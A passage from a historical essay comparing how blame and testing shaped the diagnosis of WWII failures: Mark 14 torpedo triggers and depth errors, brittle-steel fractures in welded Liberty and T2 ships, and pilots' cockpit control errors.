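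The Bureau's sinking of one hulk in 1926 could not have revealed this, and it was poor evidence that the trigger was reliable even at Newport. A trigger that fails half the time still has an even chance of passing a single test. To be 95 percent confident that a trigger works at least nine times in ten, a tester needs 29 successes in a row, because a trigger that works only nine times in ten has just under a 5 percent chance of producing them. At $10,000 each, 29 torpedoes would have cost $290,000, less than a tenth of one percent of the Navy's annual budget, though the targets would have added to that. By the time of Lockwood's net firings, submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, worth about $8 million, to very little effect.

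The Bureau also had a warning in 1939, when Newport reported that the trigger was going off early for no apparent reason. Admiral Furlong, then the Bureau's chief, arranged for a physicist to investigate. In about a week the physicist and his assistants found four causes, and he told the Bureau that Newport's engineers were not testing the trigger properly. Furlong ordered corrections, but they were inadequate.

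Combat did not expose the fault at first because the torpedoes ran too deep. Early in 1942 the Bureau advised captains to set them to pass ten feet beneath the keel. With the depth error, they passed about twenty feet beneath it, where the trigger often failed to fire and an explosion did little damage. Sometimes the errors canceled out, when a torpedo meant to strike a ship's side ran underneath it and the magnetic trigger exploded it there. After captains corrected the depth in August 1942, their torpedoes entered a ship's magnetic field from the side, and a badly adjusted trigger could fire up to 50 feet short of the hull.

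An explosion 50 feet short of a ship looks much like a hit through a periscope. Captains believed about 10 percent of their torpedoes exploded early, but the Bureau, working from the captains' combat reports, put the figure at no more than 2 percent. Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss* describes a misleading attack on 9 April 1943, when the submarine *Tunny* fired four torpedoes at one Japanese aircraft carrier from 880 yards and six at another from 650. The crew heard seven explosions, which would normally have meant two crippled carriers, but the torpedoes had gone off before reaching the ships and did only minor damage.

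Decoded Japanese messages provided better evidence. Lockwood (1947) recalled in *Communication Intelligence against the Japanese in World War II* that the Navy learned from many months of these messages that the magnetic triggers were not working properly. A Japanese officer who reported an explosion short of his ship had no reason to make excuses for an American captain. But regulations required the Navy to destroy messages containing such intelligence, so Lockwood could hardly have circulated them in an open argument with the Bureau.

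The Bureau first blamed badly adjusted brushes and warped parts in the trigger's generator, and before the end of 1942 it told Newport to redesign the device around batteries. It also proposed that torpedoes arm after 700 yards instead of 450, but the Pacific commands rejected the change. Lockwood, who had moved to Pearl Harbor, eventually asked Admiral Nimitz for permission to switch off the trigger, and Nimitz agreed.

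Nimitz's order is much more likely to date from 24 June 1943 than from 24 July. The U.S. Naval Institute, Cox and the Naval Submarine League give the June date, while NavSource follows *Torpedoes* in giving July. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tinosa I (SS-283)*, the submarine *Tinosa* left Midway on 7 July. NavSource reports that its captain checked on patrol that his magnetic triggers were off before his main attack on 24 July. This isn't proof that the order came in June, because he might have switched them off without permission, as others had. But his attack became the most famous torpedo failure of the war, and a historian could easily have given the order the same date by mistake. Only Nimitz's original dispatch could settle the matter completely.

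The order did not cover submarines based in Australia, where Rear Admiral Ralph Christie had taken over from Lockwood. Christie had led the development of the magnetic trigger as a young officer, and he forbade his crews to tamper with it. *Torpedoes* says he was not satisfied with the trigger but feared that the Navy would drop the idea for good if his command gave up on it too. In the meantime he trusted careful use and maintenance, which left his crews responsible for making a defective device work.

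### The contact trigger

When a torpedo struck a ship, the impact released a firing pin, and a spring drove the pin into a small explosive cap. The Mark 14's pin moved vertically, at right angles to the torpedo's travel. In a square hit, the torpedo stopped so abruptly that the pin jammed against its guides, or the guides bent and the pin missed the cap. Newport had noticed the friction in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger spring, but then torpedoes became faster. The Naval Submarine League history says the same mechanism had worked well in an aircraft torpedo at 33.5 knots. At 46.3 knots, the forces on it nearly doubled, since (46.3 / 33.5)² is about 1.9.

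A torpedo that hit at an angle stopped less abruptly, and its trigger usually worked. A captain who fired from the ideal position, square to the target's side, was therefore more likely to get a dud than one who fired from a poor angle.

At first, many torpedoes ran too deep to touch the target. After captains corrected the depth, the magnetic trigger often exploded the torpedo before the contact trigger could act. Once the magnetic trigger was turned off, detonation depended entirely on the contact trigger, and failures seemed to increase. Judged by the number of ships sunk, the earlier repairs would have seemed to achieve very little.

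*Tinosa*'s captain, Lieutenant Commander Daspit, met the *Tonan Maru No. 3*, the largest tanker in the Japanese fleet, on 24 July. Accounts differ over his first six torpedoes, but after he had fired them the tanker was stopped and could not get away. He then fired nine more, one at a time. In his patrol report, quoted by the Submarine Force Museum, he recorded that all nine hit and none exploded. One struck the tanker's side, turned right and leaped out of the water about a hundred feet from its stern. "I find it hard to convince myself that I saw this," Daspit wrote. When a Japanese destroyer arrived, he kept his last torpedo for the base to examine.

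The base found nothing wrong with the torpedo. On 31 August a submarine fired three torpedoes at the underwater cliffs of Kahoolawe, an uninhabited island near Maui. Two exploded and one did not. A diver attached a line to the live dud, and the men who hauled it up took it apart and found that the impact had bent the guides. Lockwood's men also dropped warheads without explosive onto steel plates, which let them repeat the impact without using up a torpedo each time.

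*Torpedoes* says that they dropped the warheads from 900 feet, which cannot be right. After falling 900 feet, a warhead would be traveling at about 143 knots, three times the speed of the torpedo. To reach the torpedo's speed of 46 knots, it would need to fall only about 94 feet (v² / 2g, ignoring air resistance). The Bureau's historians almost certainly meant 90 feet and added a zero.

Meanwhile, the Bureau fired torpedoes at armor plates suspended in Chesapeake Bay and found the same fault. It favored an even stronger spring, while the men at Pearl Harbor made the moving parts lighter by using aluminum alloy instead of steel. The final repair combined both changes. Until it was ready, captains had better results when they fired at oblique angles, which were normally considered worse.

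### The Bureau's case

The Bureau had a better case than the submariners usually admitted, because most of the figures it received were favorable and came from the fleet itself. In mid-1943 the submarine command at Pearl Harbor reported more than 600 hits and only nine contact-trigger failures from more than 1,800 torpedoes fired. The Bureau could also point to the wide gap in hit rates between the best and worst captains. And 40 percent of attacks took place at periscope depth between 7 p.m. and 6 a.m., when a captain could barely estimate a ship's course and speed or see what his torpedo had done, so an official in Washington had good reason to doubt any single report of a dud.

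The Naval Submarine League history calls the affair a scandal but concedes some points to the Bureau. It accepts that the magnetic trigger sank some, perhaps much, of the 1.4 million tons of merchant shipping that submarines had destroyed by August 1943. It also criticizes submariners for exaggerating their part in the repairs, and quotes one who was still claiming more than fifty years later that they had solved every problem without help from Newport or Washington. The Bureau was also right that the Mark 14 was basically a good torpedo, since the Navy used it until 1980.

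The figure of nine failures is much weaker evidence than it looks, however, because of how captains had to count hits. Lavelle and Vasey explain in *Second War Patrol* that the Navy let captains record a hit only if the torpedo exploded. In June 1943 the submarine *Gunnel* fired seven torpedoes at a freighter and recorded two hits and five misses. Vasey, an officer aboard, later wrote that men on the bridge had seen other torpedoes running straight at the ship, some of them after it had stopped. Those torpedoes may have run under the ship or struck it without exploding, but they counted as misses either way. The rule made the torpedo look better and the captain look worse, and the Bureau then cited low hit rates as a sign of bad shooting.

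Duds entered the official count mainly when a captain had unusual evidence. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tunny I (SS-282)*, the submarine's crew once heard a torpedo hit a tanker with a thud but no explosion. The submariners knew it had hit because some of the tanker's crew ran to the spot.

The gap between the best and worst captains is also harder to interpret than the Bureau supposed. Every captain's torpedoes had the same defects, though these hurt some captains more than others. Captains who patrolled near the magnetic equator had more trouble with the magnetic trigger, and those who took care to shoot squarely had more duds. But these differences probably can't explain a sixfold gap by themselves.

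### Nine duds in a row

*Tinosa*'s patrol can serve as a check on the fleet's figures. Nine failures in 1,800 shots is 0.5 percent, but a torpedo that misses can't be a dud. It is fairer to count only the torpedoes that struck something, which means about 600 that exploded and nine that didn't. The reported failure rate is then 9 in 609, or about 1.5 percent. If each torpedo failed independently at that rate, the chance that nine in a row would fail is

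(9 / 609)⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁷

or about one in 30 quadrillion. *Tinosa* is famous because its luck was so bad, so one should allow for all the other attacks in which the same thing might have happened. Even ten thousand such attacks would raise the chance only to about three in ten trillion. In about an hour and a half Daspit had as many duds as the fleet's report listed for 1,800 shots.

The calculation shows that the reported rate and the assumption of independence can't both be right, and in fact both were wrong. Daspit's nine shots weren't independent, because he fired the same type of torpedo from the same submarine at the same stationary ship, mostly from good positions. If 80 percent of square hits at high speed were duds, the chance of nine in a row would be 0.8⁹, or about 13 percent, which wouldn't take extraordinary bad luck.

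The tiny probability doesn't rule out crew error either, because a torpedoman who set up every trigger on *Tinosa* wrongly could also have caused nine duds. To rule that out, an investigator needs torpedoes that other people prepared. Within a month of Daspit's attack, another submarine, *Haddock*, fired 11 torpedoes at a damaged tanker without an explosion, though some of them may have missed. The Bureau's tests in Chesapeake Bay were better evidence, because the trigger failed there with no submarine crew involved.

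### How much of the delay came from blame

The table below divides the 21 months from *Sargo*'s misses to the last repair by defect. Each defect's period begins when other defects no longer hid it, so the contact trigger's period is much shorter than the 20 months that had passed since the first complaints of duds. The last column gives rough estimates.

| Defect | Period | Length | Delay probably due to blame |
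|---|---|---|---|
| Running depth | 24 December 1941 to 1 August 1942 | 7 months | 4 to 6 months |
| Magnetic trigger | August 1942 to 24 June 1943 | Nearly 11 months | 0 to 3 months |
| Contact trigger | 24 June to September 1943 | 2 to 3 months | Close to none |

For running depth, the lower figure starts at the end of March, when the Bureau had its four-foot measurement and was blaming inexperienced crews for the remaining failures. The higher figure starts with the Bureau team's visit to Pearl Harbor in late January, when it could have hung a net to test this instead of drilling the crews.

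Blame mattered less for the magnetic trigger, because the Bureau accepted that some torpedoes were exploding early and was already redesigning the device. But some captains had secretly switched their triggers off. If they had felt free to say so, the Navy could have compared their results with everyone else's, which might have saved a few months. The contact trigger took little more than two months to repair once nothing was hiding its defect.

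Blame therefore accounts for roughly four to nine of the 21 months. The overlap between the defects probably added about ten. If all three defects had been visible from the start, the Navy could have worked on them at the same time and finished in about 11 months, the length of the slowest repair. The two estimates shouldn't be added together, because in that case the argument over depth would have added no delay while the magnetic trigger was still awaiting a decision.

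The overlap between the torpedo's defects was a serious obstacle only because the Navy relied on combat to find them. Separate tests with a net and a steel plate in January 1942 could have exposed the depth error and the contact fault within weeks, before either could mask other defects.

### The German failures and Blandy's order

German U-boats had much the same trouble in 1939 and 1940, most damagingly during the invasion of Norway. According to another Naval Submarine League article, the Americans had at least one successful test of the magnetic trigger to rely on, while the Germans adopted theirs after a couple of tests that all failed. The German version could be adjusted for latitude, but the adjustment did not work well enough to make it reliable. The Royal Navy ran into the same problem and soon went back to contact triggers.

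Three navies made the same mistake, so the personal failings of a few men at Newport do not explain it well. The courts-martial that convicted four German officers at least blamed the people responsible for the weapon rather than the captains, but they were no substitute for testing it beforehand.

In a 1943 letter to Newport, Blandy complained that apparently nobody there or at the Bureau had questioned a design that had not been properly tested. He ordered a new permanent policy that the U.S. Navy would not adopt any torpedo device as standard until it had passed tests in conditions matching "as nearly as possible those which will be encountered in battle".

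Testers following the order would have found the depth error and the contact fault, because they would have had to fire full-weight torpedoes at full speed into something hard. They might not have found the problem with the magnetic trigger. The 1926 test used a real torpedo and sank a real hulk, but repeating it fifty times off Newport could still have revealed nothing about how the trigger would behave near the equator. Someone at the Bureau had to think of latitude as one of the conditions of battle in order to plan the right test.

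## Comparing the parts that broke with the parts that held: welded ships

The steel in America's wartime merchant ships had also passed its tests. At 11 p.m. on 16 January 1943, a few days after her sea trials, the tanker *Schenectady* broke in two in still water at her builder's dock in Portland, Oregon. People heard the noise a mile away. The crack ran through the deck, sides and bottom girders, and the ship folded on her bottom plating until the middle rose clear of the water. According to *Schenectady T2 tanker*, a case history from the British welding research organization TWI, the water was about 39°F and the air about 27°F.

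*Schenectady* was a T2, the standard wartime tanker. The Kaiser Company had built her under an emergency program whose yards also launched more than 2,500 Liberty ships, slow cargo ships of a single simple design. In March another T2, *Esso Manhattan*, broke in two off New York in moderate seas. Two cargo ships broke apart in North Atlantic storms the same winter. Nobody could blame *Schenectady*'s captain, because she broke at the dock, so suspicion fell on the people who had built her.

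### The case against the welders

The suspicion was reasonable. The yards had to train a huge number of welders quickly. The Truman Committee's *Investigation of the National Defense Program* (1944), a Senate report on merchant shipping, describes yards that hired ship fitters who knew little about welding, or welders who knew almost nothing about ships. One welder at the Houston yard, who started with sixty hours' experience, complained in 1944 that a hammer could knock the work loose. Examiners from the Navy, the Coast Guard and the shipbuilding industry traced the fractures in both tankers to welded joints, and TWI reports that *Schenectady*'s crack began at a defective weld.

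In April 1943 the FBI arrested seven former welders from the Bethlehem shipyards on charges of sabotaging Liberty ships. Its director, J. Edgar Hoover, said the men had admitted to faulty welding, which let them finish sooner and earn more, according to the Evening Star's *Defective Welding* (1943). He had no evidence that the Axis powers had directed them. The Evening Post's *Bridge Welding* (1943), printed that June, gives the number as eight and places them in Baltimore. They had used "bridge" welds, which leave a gap between the plates in the middle of the joint that only an X-ray can reveal. Neither newspaper reports a trial or a verdict, so the case against the men rests on Hoover's account of their confessions.

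If the confessions were accurate, these were deliberate and dangerous operator errors. But the men's motive implies that they earned more by producing more, in a yard whose inspectors could not see inside a weld. Whoever set their pay that way created a latent condition that a hurried welder could expose.

### The Truman hearings

More ships cracked the following winter. Time reported that the sides of the Liberty ship *Chief Washakie* split near Alaska in December 1943, and that she cracked twice more before reaching Puget Sound. Early in 1944 Harry Truman's Senate committee held hearings on the Liberty ships, and its witnesses disagreed about the cause of the cracks. Joseph Curran, president of the National Maritime Union, praised the ships and blamed the convoys for running them at full speed into heavy seas, often overloaded with tanks and jeeps, and bringing them home with too little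 ballast. The Seafarers Log, a rival union's paper, accused him of sabotaging the seamen's fight for safety and reported that veteran shipbuilders blamed the cracks on welding difficulties.

A third witness worked for the American Bureau of Shipping, a private society that inspects merchant ships and certifies them for insurers. According to the New York Journal-American, he said qualified inspectors were so scarce that the steel's reliability depended almost entirely on its makers' integrity. The committee had already published a report on faked inspections of steel plate at Carnegie-Illinois, a large company.

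In its own report, the committee called welding "the principal cause of a concentration of stress". Hot metal shrinks as it cools, so a welder who joins plates in the wrong order can leave a hull under strain before it carries any cargo. The report's figures are a better test of the welders than this theory. The committee found that 346 of 1,655 Liberty ships from 16 yards, or 21 percent, had cracked. The rate was 6.9 percent at Kaiser's Permanente No. 1 yard in Richmond, California, and 43.4 percent at the California yard in Los Angeles. A sixfold gap between yards that built the same ship looks like a difference in workmanship, much as the gap between submarine captains looked like a difference in shooting.

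Differences in routes and weather make that comparison less reliable. Of 679 cracking incidents in welded ships of all types, 424 happened between December and March, and the committee noted that some yards had sent more of their ships into cold waters. Kaiser also ran the Oregon yard in Portland, where the rate was 32.8 percent, nearly five times the rate at its Richmond yard. The yards may also have bought steel from different mills.

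The yard that the FBI investigated, Bethlehem's Liberty yard in Baltimore, had one of the best records. It ranked third of the 16 yards, with cracks in 20 of its 204 ships. This doesn't show that its welders did good work, because it was the only yard that still riveted the long seams between the hull plates, and a riveted seam can stop a crack.

Comparing ships from the same yards is more useful. The Delta yard in New Orleans and the California yard built some of their Liberty ships as tankers, with extra bulkheads. Of these 62 tankers, 11 (18 percent) cracked, compared with 89 (45 percent) of the two yards' 197 other Liberty ships. The same workforces built both kinds of ship, so bad welding can't easily explain the difference. The tankers may have been newer or sailed in warmer water, but the extra bulkheads are the likelier reason.

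### Notches and cold steel

Meanwhile the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, was testing the steel. Williams and Ellinger (1949), in *Investigation of Fractured Steel Plates Removed from Welded Ships*, define a *notch* as any discontinuity in a structure. The square corner of a cargo hatch, the abrupt end of a stiffening bar and a gap inside a weld are all notches. When a ship bends over a wave, the pull along the deck must pass around the hatch and concentrates at its corners, where the stress can be several times higher than in the open deck.

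A steel has high *notch sensitivity* if it breaks at a notch without absorbing much energy. Tougher steel stretches at the notch before it breaks, which absorbs energy and blunts the notch. The tip of a growing crack is itself a very sharp notch, so a crack that starts in notch-sensitive steel can cross a whole ship.

The *Charpy test* measures this. A technician cuts a small bar of steel with a V-shaped notch in one side, cools or warms it to a chosen temperature, and rests it on supports at both ends. A pendulum then strikes the side opposite the notch and breaks the bar in one blow. The energy the bar absorbs is

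E = W (h₁ − h₂)

where W is the weight of the pendulum, h₁ is the height it falls from and h₂ is the height it reaches after breaking the bar. The laboratory's pendulum carried up to 224 foot-pounds of energy and struck at 16.85 feet per second, which takes a fall of about 4.4 feet. It therefore had an effective weight of about 51 pounds, and a bar that absorbed 15 foot-pounds took about three and a half inches off its upswing.

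Ship steel absorbs far more energy when it is warm than when it is cold. Williams and Ellinger broke bars from each plate at several temperatures, usually four bars at each, and drew a curve through the averages. They called the temperature at which the curve crossed 15 foot-pounds the plate's *transition temperature*. Below it they treated the plate as brittle, so plates with lower transition temperatures were better suited to cold seas. They chose 15 foot-pounds based on experience and the rules for boilers. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it let them rank plates by a number instead of judging broken surfaces by eye.

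The notches in the test bars must be cut precisely. In one set, a machinist cut them 0.008 inches too shallow, and at 30°F those bars absorbed 56 percent more energy than correctly cut bars from the same plate.

### Where the cracks began, passed and ended

In November 1943 the Coast Guard ordered that samples of the fractured plates go to the laboratory whenever repairers removed steel from a fractured ship. By July 1947 the laboratory had steel from 60 ships. Williams and Ellinger report on 48 of those ships and give transition temperatures for 72 plates.

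The metallurgists' method depended on finding where each crack had started. A brittle crack leaves a herringbone pattern of V-shaped ridges along the broken edge, and the Vs point toward the origin. By following the ridges from plate to plate, the metallurgists could tell which plates a crack had started in, passed through, or stopped in. They cut their test bars at least an inch from the break, since the crack had not distorted the steel beyond that distance. They also compared plates of similar thickness, because thick plates tended to be more brittle.

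| Part of the crack in the plate | Plate thickness | Average transition temperature | Average energy absorbed at the temperature of the ship's failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | ¾ inch or more | About 97°F | 7.0 foot-pounds |
| Middle | ¾ inch or more | Roughly 80°F | Between the other two |
| End | ¾ inch or more | About 70°F | 11.0 foot-pounds |
| Beginning | Under ¾ inch | 112°F | 5.9 foot-pounds |
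| Middle | Under ¾ inch | Roughly 60°F | Between the other two |
| End | Under ¾ inch | 53°F | 12.2 foot-pounds |

Williams and Ellinger give the average temperatures for thin plates where cracks began and for those where cracks ended, and the 27-degree difference between the corresponding thick plates. The other temperatures are estimates from their list of individual plates.

In normal service, cracks began only in plates with a transition temperature of 69°F or higher. The warmest temperature at which a crack definitely started was 56°F, and most started between 30°F and 40°F. By this measure, every plate in which a crack began in normal service was brittle at the time.

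Of the 19 cracks that began in these 72 plates in normal service, 17 began in the more brittle half, the 36 plates with the highest transition temperatures. If transition temperature had no bearing on where cracks began, the chance of finding two or fewer in the tougher half would be about one in 20,000. The true chance is higher because some plates came from the same ship and so were not fully independent, but luck is still a poor explanation.

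The plates that cracks passed through were closer in quality to the plates where cracks stopped than to those where cracks started. Steel quality therefore seems to have mattered most when a crack was starting. Whether a crack stopped also depended on the load and on nearby structure, such as a riveted joint or a heavy fitting.

A bad weld and brittle steel could combine to cause a failure, as they did in one pair of neighboring plates. A welder had laid several inches of metal on the edge of one plate instead of in the joint, and a crack started there. The crack then turned into the other plate, which was more brittle, and ran alongside the joint, one to three inches from the weld. At 42°F, the temperature of the failure, that plate absorbed 13.0 foot-pounds of energy and the plate that held absorbed 25.4.

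The study has a large gap because all the plates came from ships that had cracked. It shows which steel failed first within those ships, but not how much brittle steel was in ships that never cracked. Perrow complained that accident investigators leave out this comparison.

### Why ordinary tests passed the steel

Buyers of ship steel required a cold bend test and a tensile test, in which a machine slowly pulls a smooth bar until it breaks. The bar had to withstand between 58,000 and 70,000 pounds per square inch, and to begin stretching permanently at no less than half its breaking strength. The specification also set a minimum stretch over eight inches, as a percentage:

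1,500,000 / tensile strength

An eight-inch length of steel with a strength of 60,000 pounds per square inch had to stretch by 25 percent, or two inches, before it broke.

Williams and Ellinger found that the failed plates would probably have passed the required tensile tests. A few narrowly missed a requirement, but these shortfalls had no particular connection with the failures. This weakens the theory that dishonest steelmakers caused the cracks, because honestly run tests would probably have let the same plates through.

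By the usual strength calculations, *Schenectady* had a wide margin of safety. TWI gives the calculated stress in the deck as 68 newtons per square millimeter, or about 9,900 pounds per square inch. That is about a sixth of the lowest strength the specification allowed, and about a third of the stress at which the steel should have begun to stretch permanently.

The tensile test used smooth, unnotched bars at room temperature. A smooth bar can thin as it stretches. The metal around the root of a notch prevents this thinning, so the stress keeps rising, and in cold steel the crystals split before they can slide past one another. Smooth and notched bars could therefore give very different results. After a motor lifeboat's anchor snapped in a storm, smooth bars from its shank stretched by half their length before breaking, yet notched bars cut near the break absorbed only about 4 foot-pounds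 at 70°F.

Like the torpedo tests at Newport, the tensile test left out the conditions that caused the failures. The Charpy test was about forty years old by then, so buyers could have required it. But *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan* (Williams and Meyerson, 1949) reports that nobody at the time recognized notch sensitivity as an important quality in ship steel. Most earlier ships had riveted hulls, where steel of this quality had served well enough.

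### Tipper's work and the Board's conclusions

In Britain, the Admiralty Ship Welding Committee gave the metallurgical work to Constance Tipper at Cambridge. She measured how much of each broken surface was crystalline, meaning that the iron crystals had split along flat planes instead of stretching. The crystalline share rose as the temperature fell, which gave her another way to locate the steel's change from tough to brittle. The Tipper test slowly pulls apart a notched piece of full-thickness plate. The steel can break in a brittle way even without a sudden blow, which helps explain how a ship could break in still water.

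Tipper also showed why a chemical formula alone could not identify good steel. Williams and Ellinger had found that brittle plates tended to have less manganese relative to their carbon. A rule requiring at least 1.8 times as much manganese as carbon would have rejected 24 of the 36 plates with transition temperatures above 75°F, but also 12 of the 36 below it. Tipper found that the size and arrangement of the crystals mattered too, so a plate with a good ratio could still be brittle if its grain was coarse.

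The Secretary of the Navy set up the official American inquiry, a Board of Investigation, on 20 April 1943. The Truman Committee quoted the Board in 1944, although Docs Populi dates it to July 1945. The U.S. Navy's *Final report of a Board of investigation* (1947) is dated 15 July 1946. The Board examined the records of 4,694 welded merchant ships and found that 970, about one in five, had fractured. Of the 25 complete fractures, 24 were across the main deck and one was across the bottom. Eight ships were lost, and 26 people died.

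According to Docs Populi's list of the Board's conclusions, the Board blamed the failures on notches combined with steel that was notch sensitive at operating temperatures. It found existing steel specifications too loose to exclude such steel. It also concluded that stresses locked into the hull by welding did not contribute materially to the failures, rejecting the theory that the Truman Committee had taken seriously. The Board considered the overall strength of the ships satisfactory and said that changes to their structure, design and construction had curbed the failures.

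The Maritime Commission, which ran the building program, had a good defense for its haste. In the first half of 1942 the enemy sank merchant ships faster than American yards could replace them. Welding saved weight and labor, and it helped the yards cut the time to build a Liberty ship from 244 days for the first to about 42. Admiral Land, the Commission's chairman, told the Truman Committee that riveted ships leaked and needed constant repair, and that welded ships survived bombs and torpedoes better. He also said that incomplete records showed more riveted ships than Liberty ships failing completely, but that comparison means little without the number of riveted ships at sea. Even in hindsight, though, having the fleet in time was worth the loss of eight ships out of 4,694.

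### Dividing the responsibility

The causes acted together, so nobody can assign each one a percentage of the blame. It is better to ask what would have happened if one cause had been absent.

Most of the fractures in the laboratory's sample would probably not have started if the steel had been tougher. The brittle steel met the specification, so in that sense it was a design defect, although plates varied between batches and some ships received better ones.

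Rounded hatch corners would have prevented many cracks even in brittle steel. About half of the serious fractures in Liberty ships began at hatch corners. The Commission had adapted the ship from an old British design for a riveted steamer. Square corners that were acceptable in a riveted hull were dangerous in a welded one.

Barriers would have kept small cracks from becoming large ones. The usual barrier was a long slot in the deck or upper side, covered by a riveted strap, so that a crack reaching the slot had no continuous steel to spread through. Williams and Ellinger say that these barriers were very effective and that they worked on ships that had already begun to crack, which shows that the rest of the hull was strong enough and that the cracks had spread because the steel was notch sensitive.

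Perfect welds would have prevented some of the cracks, but most would still have started. Williams and Ellinger found that most of the fractures began at structural notches where welding was not the main cause. They thought people often blamed the welding because ships need so much of it at corners and changes of shape, where the stress is highest anyway.

Welding could also harm steel without any mistake by the welder. In tests on ten plates, bars cut near edges that workers had shaped with a gas torch absorbed up to 48 percent less energy than bars from the interior of the same plates. Where a welder had dragged an electric arc across the surface, the loss reached 55 percent. The torch work was usually part of the approved method, while the stray arc was more often an operator error. Several fractures began at marks left by stray arcs.

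TWI makes a stronger claim about T2 tankers, saying that half their fractures began in welds away from any discontinuity in the design, but it gives no count or source. The claim is plausible, since tankers lack the large hatches where so many Liberty ships cracked, and it doesn't conflict with Williams and Ellinger, whose sample included many cargo ships. But *Schenectady* doesn't support it, because TWI places that ship's defective weld at a design detail that concentrated the stress. Another tanker, which broke in two at sea, cracked at the square-cut end of a stiffening bar. The figure should remain an open question until someone traces it to a count of fractures.

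Even if TWI is right, that wouldn't make faulty welding the main reason the tankers broke in two. A bad weld in tough steel might cause a repairable crack a few inches long, while the same weld in brittle steel could break the ship.

### Whether blame delayed the diagnosis

Suspicion of the welders seems to have caused almost no delay, because officials kept investigating the steel. The Secretary of the Navy set up the Board within days of the FBI's arrests. The National Bureau of Standards reported on *Schenectady*'s steel on 27 May 1943, just over four months after the ship broke. That report, which Williams and Ellinger quote, named notch sensitivity.

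The arrests may have made other welders less willing to admit to bad work. The Truman Committee also found that government inspectors sometimes lacked support from their superiors, so some faults probably went unreported. But the metallurgists could test the steel without anyone's testimony because they had the broken plates. The submarine force couldn't examine most of its failed torpedoes because they had sunk or exploded.

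The May report said that most hot-rolled steel was notch sensitive in the cold, but it recommended better welding and rounded corners rather than new steel. On 12 August 1943 the yards received instructions to round the hatch corners. A second report that month proposed some means of stopping cracks before they could cross the ship, and by February 1944 shipbuilders had adopted one, the slot and strap.

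Officials took much longer to accept the diagnosis. In June 1944 the Board still listed shrinkage from welding, the behavior of cold steel and the rigidity of welded hulls as possible causes that needed more research. The New York News headline *Liberty Ships Praised Despite Welding Flaws* (1944) suggests that public opinion lagged too. The Board did not settle the matter until July 1946, more than three years after the laboratory's first report. Part of that time went to testing the theory of locked-in stresses, which welding could cause even when done properly. The Board was still collecting broken plates and watching how the altered ships performed, so its caution was reasonable.

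New steel specifications took longest. In June 1945 the laboratory called tensile tests "wholly inadequate" for accepting ship steel, and in February 1949 Williams and Ellinger were still urging buyers to add some measure of notch sensitivity. During the war, steel had been too scarce for buyers to be selective, and the mills made what their existing methods allowed. By the early 1950s, according to TWI, engineers were using the 15 foot-pound transition temperature as a reference, though later research showed the figure didn't suit every kind of steel.

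A new specification couldn't help ships already at sea. After the tanker *Capitan* broke in two in December 1948, the Ship Structure Committee told the ship's Argentine owners that the crew could have done nothing to foresee or prevent the break. Riveted barriers were still the only remedy the committee could offer for existing ships. In February 1952, two more T2 tankers, *Pendleton* and *Fort Mercer*, broke in two on the same day off Cape Cod.

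## Comparing errors across operators: wartime cockpits

Investigators can study pilots' mistakes by counting them, although a mistake leaves no specimen like the broken ship's plates that metallurgists could test years later. If many trained people make the same mistake with one layout of controls, and similar people rarely make it with another, the layout is a cause of the mistake.

### An example with invented counts

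Suppose an air force flies two types of transport aircraft. In type A, the levers for the wheels and the flaps are identical and side by side, while in type B they are two feet apart. A hundred pilots fly each type, half new and half experienced. An investigator counts how often a pilot raises the wheels after landing when he meant to raise the flaps. All the numbers in this example are invented.

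| Pilots | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| New | 12 errors in 2,500 landings | 1 error in 2,500 landings |
| Experienced | 8 errors in 2,500 landings | 1 error in 2,500 landings |
| All | 20 errors in 5,000 landings | 2 errors in 5,000 landings |

Experience cuts the errors in type A by a third, so training helps. Moving from type A to type B cuts them by 90 percent. If the layout made no difference, each of the 22 errors would be equally likely to happen in either type, and the chance of two or fewer in type B would be

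(1 + 22 + 231) / 2²² ≈ 0.00006

or about one in 16,500.

The calculation treats the errors as independent. If one clumsy pilot made 15 of the 20 errors in type A, the investigator has learned very little about the levers. The pilots of type A might also fly more often at night or into shorter fields. Ideally, the same pilots would fly both types. The comparison of hit rates among submarine captains was different because the equipment was the same and the operators varied.

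### 460 errors with controls

In December 1945 the psychologist Paul Fitts and Captain Richard Jones began collecting accounts of pilots' mistakes at the Aero Medical Laboratory at Wright Field, Ohio. Air & Space Forces Magazine (1947) published a long summary of their first report. Fitts and Jones noted that the Air Force customarily sent accidents caused by broken equipment or poor maintenance to engineers, and those attributed to pilot error to the people in charge of selection, training and operations. Cockpit designers therefore had no particular reason to read the file on an accident once a board had attributed it to pilot error.

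Fitts and Jones asked pilots to describe in detail an error they had made, or had watched someone else make, in using a cockpit control. They gathered the accounts through individual talks, group interviews and written reports. They accepted only factual descriptions of real flights, to keep out the pilots' theories. They sorted 460 errors into six classes.

| Class of error | Number | Share | A common example |
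|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution: using one control in place of another | 229 | 50% | Moving the propeller control instead of the throttle |
| Adjustment: moving a control too far, too slowly or in the wrong order | 83 | 18% | Turning the fuel selector to the wrong tank |
| Forgetting: not using a control at the proper time | 83 | 18% | Taking off with the rudder or elevator locked |
| Reversal: moving a control the wrong way | 27 | 6% | Trimming the aircraft in the wrong direction |
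| Unintentional activation | 24 | 5% | Catching a switch on a sleeve |
| Inability to reach a control | 14 | 3% | Putting one's head down to find a fuel selector |

The largest group of substitution errors, 89 in all, involved the engine levers. Twin-engine aircraft had three sets of levers, for the throttles, the propellers and the fuel mixture, and manufacturers arranged them differently.

| Aircraft | Left | Center | Right |
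|---|---|---|---|
| B-25 bomber | Throttles | Propellers | Mixture |
| C-47 transport | Propellers | Throttles | Mixture |
| C-82 transport | Mixture | Throttles | Propellers |

One pilot who was used to the B-25 was landing a C-47 and needed more power to reach the runway. He reached for the levers on the left, where the B-25 had its throttles, and pushed the propeller controls forward instead. The engines sounded as if they were gaining power, which hid the mistake, but he was high enough to correct it. In a C-82, the same habit would have put his hand on the mixture controls.

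None of these three cockpits was necessarily bad by itself. A pilot who flew only C-47s could have learned the levers well. The trouble arose because the air force moved pilots between aircraft whose makers had not agreed on an arrangement, so it was more a latent condition than a defect in any one design. Fitts and Jones estimated that a lack of uniformity directly or indirectly caused more than half of all the control errors. They also believed that a pilot with thousands of hours in one or two older models might be more likely than a novice to make such mistakes in a new one. That would be hard to explain by poor training, but they did not measure it.

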